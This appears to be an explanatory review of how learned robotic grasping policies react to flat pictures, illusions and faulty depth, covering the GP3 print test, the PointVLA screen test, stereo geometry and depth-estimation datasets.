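# How Learned Robotic Grasping Policies Respond to Visual Illusions and Misleading Flat Images

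## How a learned policy gets from camera images to a grasp

Robotic grasping means closing a robot hand on an object firmly enough to lift it. It is part of robot manipulation, which Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) define in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* as perceiving a scene, planning, and then physically changing it by grasping, moving or using objects. The most common hand is the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that slide together and apart. A learned grasping policy is a neural network that takes camera images, the robot's measured position and often a written instruction, and outputs the motion of the arm and gripper.

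Training adjusts the policy's network until certain patterns in the image lead to certain motions, without an engineer writing rules for what a mug looks like. A printed photograph or reflection of a mug can contain many of the same patterns as a real one, so the arm may reach for something that is not there. How vulnerable a policy is to this error depends partly on its inputs, which differ considerably between kinds of policy.

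### Kinds of policy

The grasp-quality network is an older design. In *Dex-Net 2.0*, Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) placed a depth camera above a table to produce a depth map, an image whose pixels hold distance from the camera. Software proposed several hundred candidate grasps, each a pair of opposing points on the object. A network then estimated each grasp's probability of success from the surrounding patch of depth map and the gripper's distance from the camera. The robot carried out the highest-scoring grasp it could reach without hitting the table. After training on 6.7 million synthetic examples, the system succeeded in 93% of trials on eight known objects. The score doesn't depend on colour, so the system should find almost nothing to grasp in a photograph lying flat on the table. But errors in the depth map caused some grasps to fail, because the camera had missed a thin part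 of the object and that region looked like free space.

Visuomotor policies go straight from images to motion, without listing candidate grasps first. Many learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded motions from the recorded images. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which each camera has its own encoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers. The policy then starts from random noise and refines it, step by step, into a short sequence of actions that fits those numbers.

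A vision-language-action model, or VLA, builds on a network already trained on large collections of images and text. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA as a function from past observations and an instruction to the next several actions. One current example is the 2.4-billion-parameter model in *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), trained at Microsoft Research Asia. By default it takes four images: the present view from the main camera, the same camera's view one second earlier, and one view from each wrist. It also receives the instruction, the robot's state and the cameras' field-of-view angles. It outputs a sequence of 30 actions, each giving a position, an orientation and a gripper opening for each arm. The policy is RGB-only, meaning its visual input is colour images with no measured depth. But it outputs positions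 in space relative to the camera, so every action specifies a distance that is not given in any of the inputs.

World action models predict future observations together with actions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model built at NVIDIA on top of a video generator. DreamZero jointly produces the next stretch of video and the matching arm motion about seven times a second. After the robot moves, real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, which keeps prediction errors from accumulating.

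Agentic policies need no robot-specific training. A general-purpose AI model receives images, calls a tool that moves the robot, then receives new images and calls the tool again. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a tool that moves the gripper by at most 20 cm per call, and varied what the model received on four simulated tasks. It succeeded in 47.5% of trials with colour images alone, 60.0% with the cameras' positions and optical parameters added, and 67.5% with a true depth map. Each setting had only 40 trials, so the last two results differ by just three trials. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) also found that accurate depth helped, in a much larger comparison with 3,720 simulated episodes per depth source. Control programs developed by AI agents did 16.4 percentage points better with accurate camera depth than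 with depth estimated from a single image.

### Cameras and the control loop

Most current set-ups combine a fixed camera with a wrist camera. The fixed camera stands beside or above the workspace and shows all of it. The wrist camera is mounted on the arm just behind the gripper and gives a close-up that changes as the arm moves. The real robot in *OVOGO* (2026) has one of each. Both can measure depth, but the policy receives only their colour images, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. A wrist camera alone leaves most of the scene out of frame, so *ECHO* (2026) supplements a wrist-only policy with a record of where the arm has been. A moving camera adds parallax, which means that nearer points shift more than distant ones between two viewpoints.

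Under closed-loop control, the robot acts, takes new images and acts again, so later images can correct an early mistake. But policies usually predict a chunk of actions, and the controller executes some or all of the chunk before the policy uses new images. In *OVOGO*, the policy, a VLA named π0.5, runs 32 actions between sets of images, so a misleading image affects all 32. If the next image is misleading in the same way, the policy repeats the error.

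The gripper provides a check that does not depend on the cameras, because its fingers stop before closing fully if an object is between them. The agent in *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) receives the measured finger positions separately from its last open or close command. It can therefore detect an empty grasp (closing and lifting with no object inside), but only after the arm has gone to the wrong place.

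### Why one image leaves distance open

An ideal camera follows the pinhole relation:

image size = focal length × object size ÷ distance

For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a 4 cm cube 40 cm away spans 600 × 4 ÷ 40 = 60 pixels, and a 6 cm cube 60 cm away spans 600 × 6 ÷ 60 = 60 pixels. No method can tell the two cubes apart from their image width alone. A policy that mistakes the small cube for the large one aims 20 cm too far, which drives the gripper towards the table if the camera is overhead. A policy that makes the opposite mistake closes the gripper 20 cm short of the cube.

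The error in distance is proportional to the error in size, so overestimating an object's size by 10% means overestimating its distance by 10%. At half a metre, that is 5 cm, the full opening width of the gripper in the *Dex-Net 2.0* experiments.

The point where an object meets the table can show how far away it is. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) gives the relation for a level camera: distance = focal length × camera height ÷ how far below the image centre the object touches the ground. With the camera 20 cm above the table, the near cube meets the table 300 pixels below the centre and the far one 200 pixels below. The two images now differ, and the policy doesn't need to know the cubes' sizes. It does need the camera's height and tilt, which may be part of why camera parameters helped GPT-6 Astra.

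But this relation holds only for an object that stands on the table. If the 4 cm cube sits on a hidden stand 6.7 cm high, still at 40 cm, its outline falls exactly where the 6 cm cube's would, so the image is ambiguous again. This problem, called scale ambiguity, extends to entire scenes. A model village and a real one can give the same picture when photographed from matching positions. Networks that estimate depth from one image typically return only relative depth for this reason, and the navigation system in *CeRLP* (2026) has to recover the scale from the geometry of the ground.

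Contact height is one of several pictorial cues, which are hints of depth that a single flat image can contain. The table follows the list in van Dijk and de Croon. For six of the cues, its definitions are close to those in *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives a simple way to fake each cue.

| Cue | What it normally indicates | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar size | A mug with a small image is far away | Substitute a miniature or an oversized copy |
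| Height in the image | Of two objects on a table, the higher one in the frame is farther | Raise the nearer object on a hidden stand |
| Overlap | An object that covers part of another is nearer | Cut a notch in the nearer object so that the farther one seems to cover it |
| Linear perspective | Parallel edges converge with distance | Draw converging lines on a flat board |
| Texture gradient | A surface pattern looks finer farther away | Print a pattern that shrinks towards one side |
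| Shading and shadow | Surfaces curve, and objects rest where their shadows meet them | Paint highlights and a shadow on flat card |
| Focus blur | Blurred things lie in front of or behind the plane of focus | Print part of the picture blurred |
| Haze | Very distant things look pale and bluish | Print in pale, bluish colours (irrelevant at arm's length) |

A good photograph reproduces nearly all of these at once, because every one of them is a property of the image.

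These cues are still useful, though some are much weaker than others. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, checked two of them against sensor depth in real photographs. When one object was clearly lower in the frame than another, it was nearer in 76.3% of pairs. When one appeared clearly larger, it was nearer in only 58.1%. The eleven vision-language models in the study lost accuracy when either cue was misleading, and eight of them lost more when the misleading cue was vertical position. The older depth network that van Dijk and de Croon examined, which was trained on road scenes, favored vertical position more strongly. Its distance estimate followed a car's vertical position and did not change when only the car's size did.

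In one example from *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a rendered scene shows a cube near the camera and, behind it, a gap between two other objects. The cube looks too wide for the gap because it spans 132 pixels in the image and the gap only 60, but on the ground the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85, so it would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit, and all three reversed their answer when given a map of the scene from above. Judging whether a gripper's two fingers fit between a cup and a bottle is the same kind of problem. These tests show a weakness in the kind of model that VLAs and agentic policies are built on, but they collect answers in words, and a weakness in answering questions does not necessarily lead to a failed grasp.

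### What counts as being fooled

A policy counts as fooled when the robot moves toward, closes on or avoids something because of an appearance that does not match the physical scene. Judging by the robot's motion is sensible because most VLAs output only motion, so there is no stated belief to examine. Some agentic policies also write a note with each move, but a correct note does not help if the gripper still goes to the wrong place.

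*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines two failures. Phantom targeting means directing a manipulation action at the apparent location of something that is not there, in this paper a reflected object. Spatial mislocalization means acting at the wrong place for a real target, without clear evidence of aiming at a phantom. Avoiding something that is not there gets less attention, but *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026) reports a clear case from navigation. A model working from colour images often mistook shadows for obstacles and predicted collisions on open ground, while the same model with depth input did not.

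A policy can miss a grasp without being fooled by an illusion. In *StereoPolicy* (2026), RGB-only policies could locate a piece of toast and still misalign the gripper because they were imprecise, although nothing in the scene had a false appearance. Showing that an illusion caused a miss requires a matched control, which is the same scene without the misleading cue.

Three neighbouring problems need separating from illusions, and none of the borders is sharp.

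A plain distractor is a real object that is the wrong one for the task. If the instruction names a cup and the gripper closes on a bowl, the bowl's position and shape are still what they appear to be. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) makes a similar distinction for failures in clutter, separating contact with the wrong object from a failed grasp of the right one. A plastic lemon is a borderline case because the grasp will succeed, but the object isn't a real lemon. It seems best to count it as an illusion only when the difference matters to the task, such as squeezing juice.

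Image corruption, such as sensor noise or a smeared lens, degrades the picture of an ordinary scene, whereas in an illusion the camera works properly but the scene is misleading. Glass falls between the two. The best system in *StereoPolicy* hung a glass cup on a rack in only 3 of 20 trials, and the paper attributes the difficulty to refraction and faint edges. As with an illusion, the problem comes from the scene, but the image mostly lacks information about the cup and does not clearly suggest anything false.

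Optimized attacks use a pattern that an algorithm has adjusted to change a particular network's output, whether or not the pattern resembles anything to a person. A photograph of a mug needs no such tuning, and any effect it has comes from looking like a mug. But if an experimenter prints two hundred photographs of mugs, tries them all on one robot and keeps the one that the gripper reaches for most reliably, the selection is itself a search for an image that works on that particular policy. Each photograph is still an ordinary illusion, but the chosen one's success rate is weak evidence of how the policy would respond to a photograph picked at random.

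## Printed and displayed pictures of objects

Suppose a robot has learned to pick up a crumpled paper ball, and someone replaces the ball with a printed photograph of it. If the camera images barely change, so does the policy's output. The arm moves over the print, and the gripper descends to about the height at which it closed on real balls during training. It closes on air or scrapes the paper, then lifts. The next image still shows a ball on the desk, so a policy with no record of its last attempt reaches again.

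Only two published experiments seem to have tested how grasping policies on real robots respond to pictures of objects, one with a print and one with a screen. Both appear in papers that introduce a new policy, and in both the new policy is the only one tested that does not try to grasp the picture.

### The flat paper ball

In *GP3*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's DAMO Academy tested an RGB-only policy of the same name on a two-armed robot with one camera facing the desk from the front and one on each wrist. The team recorded 100 successful demonstrations for each of four household tasks, one of which was to pick up a paper ball and throw it away. They then printed a picture of the ball and laid it on the desk, where it looked the same as a real ball from the front camera.

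Three policies reached for the print: Diffusion Policy with three cameras, GP3 with a single camera, and SPA with three cameras. (SPA's image encoder had learned about three-dimensional shape by rendering scenes from several viewpoints.) GP3 with three cameras did not reach for it, and it picked up a real ball when one replaced the print. Qian and colleagues give no trial count for this test, so each result could rest on a single attempt. They do give counts for the ordinary tasks:

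| Policy | Cameras | Real paper ball | All four tasks | Flat print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 1 | 8/20 | 17/80 | not reported |
| Diffusion Policy | 3 | 5/20 | 13/80 | reached for it |
| SPA | 1 | 3/20 | 15/80 | not reported |
| SPA | 3 | 7/20 | 23/80 | reached for it |
| GP3 | 1 | 14/20 | 51/80 | reached for it |
| GP3 | 3 | 18/20 | 69/80 | left it alone |

The 18 out of 20 result matters because a policy that often fails to start moving would often not reach for a print either. The two versions of GP3 provide the most informative comparison because they share an encoder design and a set of demonstrations and differ mainly in the number of cameras.

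### Why a second view can expose a print

A simple formula gives the size of the parallax between two views. The distance between the two camera positions is the baseline, and the shift of a point's image in pixels is the disparity:

disparity = focal length × baseline ÷ distance

If two cameras with a focal length of 600 pixels are mounted 10 cm apart and look straight down from 60 cm above a desk, a point on the desk shifts by 600 × 10 ÷ 60 = 100 pixels between the two images. The top of a 6 cm ball is only 54 cm from the cameras, so it shifts by 600 × 10 ÷ 54 ≈ 111 pixels, about 11 more than the desk. A print of the ball, including its printed highlights and shadow, shifts by the same 100 pixels as the desk.

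Unlike the pictorial cues, this cue can't be faked with a flat print. Only a display that sends a different picture to each camera could fake it. The comparison doesn't require knowing the ball's true size. It also doesn't require very accurate camera positions, because an error that shifts the ball and the desk equally cancels out.

The difference between a ball and a print is small by the time it reaches a policy, though. GP3 and the other colour-image policies in its comparison take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 640-pixel-wide image to a width of 224 multiplies every horizontal shift by 0.35, so an 11-pixel shift becomes about 4 pixels. Many image encoders first cut the image into square patches 14 or 16 pixels wide, which makes the shift about a quarter of a patch.

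For an object of height h on a desk at distance Z, the extra shift is focal length × baseline × h ÷ (Z × (Z − h)). The table gives this shift for a few cases, with the same focal length and baseline.

| On the desk | Camera height | Extra shift at 640 pixels | Extra shift at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper ball, 6 cm high | 60 cm | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Paper ball, 6 cm high | 30 cm | 50.0 | 17.5 |
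| Thick phone, 1 cm high | 60 cm | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Print of either | any | 0 | 0 |

Halving the camera height makes the ball's signal more than four times as large, so a wrist camera has much better evidence late in the approach than at the start. At 224 pixels and 60 cm, a one-pixel error in matching the two views corresponds to about 1.7 cm of height, so this method can barely distinguish a real phone from a photograph of one. The paper ball was therefore a fairly easy test object, and GP3's result may not extend to thin objects.

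Unlike the pair above, GP3's front and wrist cameras look from very different directions, which adds a second clue. A ball looks round from every direction, while a printed disc seen from 30 degrees above the desk looks only half as tall as it is wide. To pass for a ball at that angle, the print must be about twice as long as it is wide, and a wrist camera looking straight down would then show an obvious oval. Widely separated views make the print easier to detect in principle, but they make it harder to find the same crease or edge in both images.

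### Where GP3's geometry comes from

GP3's image encoder starts from VGGT, a network that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from several ordinary photographs. VGGT is a transformer, so each patch of its input can draw information from other patches through a mechanism called attention. Some of its layers link patches within one image, and its global attention layers link patches across all the images, which lets the network relate a crease in the front view to the same crease in a wrist view.

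Qian and colleagues trained this encoder further on 150,000 simulated and 20,000 real frames of robot scenes. Each frame came with its true camera parameters and a depth map, so depth data shaped the encoder even though the finished policy works without a depth sensor. Training minimized a sum of two errors:

loss = camera error + depth error

The camera error compares the predicted camera parameters with the true ones, which matters because the wrist cameras move. The depth error compares predicted and true depth at each pixel, as well as how depth changes from one pixel to the next. If the encoder predicts a ball-shaped bump where the surface is flat, the loss rises for both the wrong depth and the wrong slopes. The encoder also predicts a weight for each pixel so that difficult regions count for less. A further term in the loss keeps it from setting all the weights near zero.

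The original VGGT could not reconstruct scenes properly from 224-pixel images, but after the extra training, the encoder did about as well with them as with 518-pixel images. On two simulated tasks outside the training set, retraining cut the average error of the reconstructed points by 72%. These results make it more plausible that the encoder's output preserves a difference of a few pixels, though the paper doesn't measure this for the print.

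GP3 learned actions only in a second stage. A small policy network took the encoder's features and the robot's state as input and learned to reproduce the demonstrated motions. The written instruction adjusted the global attention layers so that they gave more weight to task-relevant parts of the scene when comparing views. The team excluded the four real test tasks from the encoder's geometry training, so the encoder had to rely on what it had learned about depth from other scenes.

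### Why three cameras are not enough by themselves

Diffusion Policy had the same three views in the print test, so its input contained the evidence that the ball was flat, but the policy would not necessarily use it. Each view passes through its own encoder. To detect the print, the policy would have to preserve a detail's precise position in one encoder's output, match it to the same detail in another's, and calculate the difference in position while allowing for the wrist's movement. Imitation training doesn't directly reward these steps. In all 100 demonstrations, what looked like a ball was a ball, so the front view alone was usually enough to predict where the arm should go.

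*EATR-Stereo* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, makes the same point about policies that simply receive two images side by side. Such a policy keeps both images, but nothing forces its spatial reasoning to be consistent between them. The paper proposes a layer that uses the main view to look up matching information in the second.

Results on ordinary tasks also suggest that adding camera views does not always help. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 17 of 80 trials with one camera and 13 of 80 with three, a difference small enough to be chance. On 15 simulated tasks, Qian and colleagues found that their encoder, before its robot-specific training, succeeded in 56.0% of trials with one view, 66.1% with two and 61.8% with four. After that training, and with instruction-guided attention added, four views did best, at 83.9%.

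*ExStereo* (2026) found a larger gap on a real two-armed robot. StereoVLA, an existing policy built to use stereo images, succeeded in 11 of 60 trials across three tasks, compared with 16 for π0.5, a standard VLA. Adding an explicit representation of the stereo information to π0.5 raised its total to 36, and an additional training stage raised it to 50. None of these trials included a picture of an object, so they show only that a policy's way of processing two views can greatly affect how well it grasps real objects.

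SPA's failure is harder to explain because its encoder did learn from several viewpoints. Qian and colleagues argue that its spatial features are too coarse for precise work. Such features could miss a signal of only a few pixels, but Qian and colleagues did not test this explanation on the print.

### The photo on the conveyor belt

The screen test came six months before the print test, and its successful policy received measured geometry instead of having to infer it from colour. In *PointVLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used two robot arms to pack laundry detergent from a conveyor belt into a box. They replaced the detergent with a screen that lay on the belt and showed a photo of it. The screen closely resembled a bottle from the camera above the belt, though it looked nothing like one from the side.

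Four policies without measured depth each failed all three trials: OpenVLA, Diffusion Policy, a billion-parameter version of Diffusion Policy, and DexVLA. OpenVLA and DexVLA tried to grasp the photo, and DexVLA kept trying in a loop. PointVLA succeeded in all three trials, which evidently means it did not try to grasp the photo. Three trials is very few, since a policy that ignored the photo only half the time would still pass all three one time in eight.

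PointVLA is DexVLA with a point cloud added, so these two policies make the cleanest comparison. The point cloud is a set of measured positions in space from a depth camera above the workspace. A small network encodes it, and PointVLA adds the result to the signal in five of the 32 blocks of the module that produces actions. Li and colleagues chose where to add it by skipping blocks during a shirt-folding task. Skipping any of the early blocks seriously harmed performance, often because the gripper no longer closed tightly, but the policy could do without up to five consecutive later blocks. The colour images still pass through the vision-language model, as in DexVLA, so the photo's resemblance to a bottle remains part of the input, but the point cloud gives the action module information that can lead it to act differently.

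The two policies also each completed at least one of the real packing task's five steps in 9 of 11 runs, so PointVLA's inaction with the photo probably doesn't come from a general tendency not to act. OpenVLA and Diffusion Policy completed a step in only 3 of 11 runs, so their failures with the photo are less informative.

A second experiment in the same paper, using real bread in plain view, helps explain the first. The robot had learned to pick up bread from a 3 mm layer of foam, and the team then raised the foam to 52 mm. PointVLA succeeded in all five trials. The same four policies failed all five, pushing down on the bread and trying to grasp it at the old height. They had apparently learned to go to a particular height whenever the image showed bread, and a policy that works this way cannot detect that a photo is flat.

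### Prints, screens and cutouts as test objects

The choice of flat picture affects what a test measures. A print lying on the desk is the simplest case, because it is almost level with the desk. However, a policy might respond to the white border around the picture instead of to its flatness. Cutting the picture out along the object's outline removes the border.

A screen can show hundreds of pictures without anyone touching the scene, so it suits larger tests. But it is thick, so its picture sits perhaps a centimetre or more above the belt. It also gives off light and reflects lamps, and its glass may disturb a depth sensor. These properties leave some doubt about whether PointVLA, in the conveyor test, responded to the missing bottle or to an odd patch in the point cloud.

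A cutout standing upright is probably the hardest of these to detect from the front. It rises from the desk at the right place, and its outline has the right height and distance, but it doesn't bulge. Suppose two cameras 10 cm apart face it from 60 cm. The nearest point of a real 6 cm ball centred at that distance would be 57 cm away and would shift about 5 pixels more than the card between the two views, or less than 2 after the images are shrunk to 224 pixels. A camera looking down from above would show the card as a thin line. A standing card also complicates scoring, because the gripper may lift it, and a test that counts only empty grasps would then record no error.

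There seem to be no later tests of grasping policies with prints, screens or cutouts. The closest newer experiment, by Liu and colleagues, uses mirrors. The policies in the two picture tests all date from 2025 or earlier, and it is still unknown how a current agentic policy would respond to a photo on the desk.

### Is a print just unfamiliar?

One could argue that these tests provide little evidence about illusions, because the policies had never been trained with a print or screen in place of the object, and neural networks often behave badly outside their training data. On this view, reaching for a photo is a failure to generalize, and training on a few demonstrations with photos would fix it.

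Demonstrations that include printed pictures may well help, but unfamiliarity doesn't determine what a policy does. Neither GP3's demonstrations nor Diffusion Policy's included the print, yet GP3 with three cameras did not try to grasp it. According to the papers, the policies that failed carried out the grasp that would have been right for the real object, rather than behaving erratically. This is what one would expect if they responded to the picture as they would to the object.

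The objection applies more strongly to the policies that passed. A policy may stall on unfamiliar input, and a stalled arm looks the same as one that stopped because the policy correctly detected a flat surface. The later test with a real ball proves that GP3 could still grasp, but not that it would grasp an unfamiliar solid object. PointVLA may instead have learned to wait whenever the point cloud showed nothing there, since its recordings from a moving belt probably included moments before a bottle arrived. That would still be a sensible use of depth, but a narrower skill than telling photos from objects.

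A better test would include both pictures of objects and solid objects that offer little colour or texture to go by. One of the four real-world test sets in *Any3D-VLA* (2026) consists of such solid objects, some transparent, some in a single plain colour and some matching the tabletop. The paper's policy, which uses point clouds, did better than the alternatives on this set and on the other three. A policy that grasped these objects and ignored photographs would be responding to shape, but nobody seems to have tested the same policy on both.

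Both picture tests also lack a control with a blank sheet or a switched-off screen, which matters most for the policies that failed. After 100 demonstrations that all end in a successful grasp, an arm might move to the usual spot and close its gripper even if the desk were empty. Diffusion Policy picked up the real ball in only 5 of 20 trials, so it may have reached toward the print more because it was repeating the trained motion than because of the picture.

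## False depth from estimators and sensors

PointVLA did not try to grasp the photo of a bottle on the conveyor belt, apparently because its depth camera measured no bottle there. This protection works only if the depth is correct. Some policies use a network to estimate depth from colour images, and others measure it with a sensor. Both methods fail, often on different surfaces. A policy can also ignore correct depth, so a missed grasp alone does not show whether the depth was wrong or the policy failed to use it.

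### How networks estimate distance

A monocular depth network takes one image and outputs a distance for every pixel. It trains on large collections of images with known depth and learns which pictorial cues usually go with which distances. Its output is therefore a guess based on similar-looking scenes.

A stereo network takes two images from cameras mounted side by side and finds the same point in both. *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical design. An encoder turns each image into a grid of features. The network compares the features at each position in the left image with those at every position in the same row of the right image, and stores the similarity scores in a table called a cost volume. Another module then refines a rough disparity map step by step, looking up these scores each time. Rearranging the parallax formula gives the distance as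 focal length × baseline ÷ disparity.

Stereo matching works only if each point has one clearly best match. On a plain white table, many positions along an image row match equally well. A repeating pattern produces equally good matches at specific wrong distances. Suppose a checked cloth repeats every 2 cm and lies 60 cm below two cameras that are 10 cm apart, each with a focal length of 600 pixels. The true disparity is 100 pixels, and the pattern repeats every 20 pixels. Disparities of 80 and 120 pixels therefore match just as well, but they correspond to distances of 75 cm and 50 cm. The edge of the cloth or a stain can identify the correct match, but only if it is in view.

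### Pictures that defeat a single view

A flat picture with strong perspective has plenty of detail for stereo to match, so stereo does well, but its pictorial cues all indicate depth that isn't there. Bartolomei and colleagues built MonoTrap, a test set of 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, or like transparent surfaces with things behind them. Two monocular networks, Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro, had average errors of 53% and 48% of the true distance, even after the researchers rescaled each output to fit the true depth. A rescaling method less sensitive to outliers reduced these errors to 28% and 21%. RAFT-Stereo, a standard stereo network, had an error of 5%.

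A depth estimate for a flat picture can depend as much on the picture's surroundings as on the picture itself. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and billboards, and cropped each one four times around the illusion. In one example, Depth Anything V2 estimated a painted stretch of road as flat when the whole street was in view, but produced large false obstacles when the image showed only the painted part. A wrist camera's view narrows in a similar way as it approaches a desk, so a monocular network could correctly estimate a printed sheet as flat at the start of the approach and get it wrong near the end.

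A network can correctly estimate that a surface is flat and still put it at the wrong distance. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent depth estimators on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. An image counted as a failure if fewer than half its pixels had an estimated depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The best estimator failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over seven datasets. In 78.8% of all failures, the estimated shape of the scene was right and only its scale was wrong.

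Two of their results are directly relevant to robots. In one dataset, a camera on a robot arm follows the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once without. The average failure rate was 30% with objects and 49% without, probably because a bare table has little of known size on it. The other result concerns flat boards covered with posters, which all 11 models placed too close in all four recordings, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. At that rate, a board 1 m away would be estimated at 43 to 56 cm. The models had no such consistent bias on boards without posters. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, because the recordings with and without posters were separate.

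### The 3D-Visual-Illusion dataset

The largest collection of images for this problem comes from Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*. It has almost 3,000 scenes and covers five kinds of illusion:

- inpainting: scenes painted on a wall or floor
- picture: images printed or drawn on paper
- replay: video playing on a screen
- holography: holographic displays
- mirror: reflections in shiny or transparent surfaces

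Most of the training data came from 5,226 web videos with 52 million frames. A vision-language model discarded unsuitable frames and people removed blurry or obstructed ones, leaving 176,530. These had no measured depth, so the team constructed it. Depth Anything V2 produced a first estimate, which was completely wrong inside the illusions. Annotators then marked each illusion and a neighbouring region on the same surface, such as the bare wall around a mural. Software fitted a plane to the neighbouring region and extended it across the illusion.

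The fit doesn't require the camera's focal length, because a plane in space is also a plane when plotted as disparity against image position. To make stereo pairs, the team shifted each pixel of the original image by its corrected disparity and filled the gaps. Web videos of mirrors were hard to find, so the team made some with AI video generators, which added 2,382 frames.

The test set contains 617 real frames from 72 scenes, taken with a stereo camera next to a LiDAR depth camera that supplied the reference depth. It includes only the inpainting, picture and replay illusions, and the published scores pool all three. Yao and colleagues used an existing dataset, Booster, to test on glass and shiny objects. The table gives the percentage of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than 5 pixels.

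| Estimator | Input | Flat illusions | Booster, transparent parts | Booster, other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | one image | 30.6 | 50.9 | 19.3 |
| Depth Pro, rescaled to the truth | one image | 24.7 | 40.4 | 23.1 |
| Metric3D, rescaled to the truth | one image | 40.4 | 47.6 | 15.2 |
| DUSt3R | several views | 36.6 | 50.2 | 17.9 |
| VGGT | several views | 37.2 | 55.8 | 12.2 |
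| RAFT-Stereo | stereo pair | 3.0 | 47.5 | 8.6 |
| Selective-RAFT | stereo pair | 2.6 | 49.6 | 9.9 |
| Yao and colleagues' combination | stereo pair | 3.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 |

The flat illusions barely affected the stereo networks, although according to the abstract, binocular methods are fooled too. The stereo networks had trouble mainly with transparent parts, while the monocular networks did badly on both. The paper doesn't properly test holograms, and its results don't show whether a screen is harder than a print.

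VGGT's result is the most surprising, because VGGT receives several views and GP3's encoder starts from it. Yao and colleagues say that VGGT and DUSt3R combine matching with learned monocular cues, and that the monocular cues tend to override the matching in scenes like these. GP3 did not reach for the flat paper ball, so its extra training on robot scenes may have mattered more than the VGGT design. Nobody seems to have tested GP3's encoder on these illusions.

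Yao and colleagues' own method tries to use whichever estimate is reliable at each place. One branch computes stereo disparity and another runs Depth Anything V2 on the left image. A vision-language model then receives the image and both maps, with a prompt asking about mirrors, glass and windows. A further network turns the model's internal features into a confidence map for the stereo result. Next, the method rescales the monocular map to agree with stereo where confidence is high:

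aligned disparity = scale × monocular disparity + shift

A final network merges the two maps, guided by the confidence map. On Booster's transparent parts, the stereo branch alone had disparity errors of more than 2 pixels at 80% of pixels. Simple merging reduced this share to 70%, and adding the vision-language model reduced it to 57%. On flat illusions, where stereo was already reliable, the combination did slightly worse than Selective-RAFT.

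A network can estimate the depth of flat illusions correctly from a single image if it has been trained on them. Nguyen and colleagues trained Depth Anything V2 to continue the surrounding surface across a painted region and keep its depth estimates for the rest of the image unchanged. On Yao and colleagues' test set, after rescaling to match the true values, 6.6% of the adapted network's pixels were wrong by more than 5 pixels, compared with 30.6% for the original. Accuracy on ordinary scenes changed little, which suggests that the network did not also learn to flatten real objects. Because of the rescaling, this test does not measure whether the network gets absolute distance right.

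### How depth sensors measure distance

Many depth cameras are stereo cameras with the matching built in. Some also project infrared dots so they can match points on a blank wall. A structured-light sensor uses the same geometry as stereo, but with a projector in place of the second camera. The projector casts a known pattern, and the sensor works out distance from how far each part of the pattern has shifted in the image.

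A time-of-flight sensor sends out light and measures how long it takes to return:

distance = speed of light × travel time ÷ 2

Time-of-flight sensors, which include LiDAR depth cameras, calculate depth from the time light takes to travel to an object and back. A depth error of 1 cm corresponds to a timing error of only 67 trillionths of a second, so many of these sensors measure the shift in a rapidly pulsing signal instead of timing a single flash.

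All three designs assume that light comes back to the camera from the first surface it meets. Polished metal reflects it in one direction, usually away from the camera, and the sensor records a hole (a pixel with no distance). Glass bends the light and lets most of it through, so the sensor may record the distance of whatever is behind the glass. *PRISM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to add realistic errors to simulated depth, mostly missing values for shiny materials and wrong values for transparent ones. Policies trained on the altered depth succeeded in 92.1% of real trials on average, 53.2 percentage points more than policies trained on unaltered simulated depth.

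A single object can produce both missing and wrong depth readings. *MIR-Depth* (2026) shows a transparent cup in front of a wrist-mounted depth camera. The depth image has holes at the cup's highlights and background distances elsewhere on the cup. A wrong distance is arguably worse than a hole, because nothing in the depth image marks it as wrong.

Errors can also spread beyond the difficult object. In *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?* (2022), time-of-flight sensors gave wrong distances for the desk, partly because light reached them indirectly. Active stereo instead lost many pixels around the edges of objects.

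In the hanging task from *StereoPolicy*, a glass cup could partly or completely vanish from the depth video while the robot held it in the air. Sadjadpour, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Morphometric Imitation* that a wineglass was invisible to their LiDAR camera, so they put ping pong balls in its bowl for the policy to detect.

### From a wrong distance to a missed grasp

*Diffusion Knows Transparency* (2025) describes a robot system that uses a network to estimate relative depth from a colour image and a printed marker of known size to set the scale. A grasp planner takes the image and the depth map and outputs the gripper's position, orientation and opening. A motion planner then computes the arm's path. None of these steps checks the distance again before the gripper closes.

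Policies that learn from depth can inherit the same error. Many of them convert each pixel into a point in space, using a formula that Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption*. For a pixel at horizontal offset u and vertical offset v from the image centre, it amounts to:

position = depth × (u ÷ focal length, v ÷ focal length, 1)

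Depth multiplies all three coordinates, so a wrong depth moves a point sideways as well as nearer or farther, unless the point is at the centre of the image.

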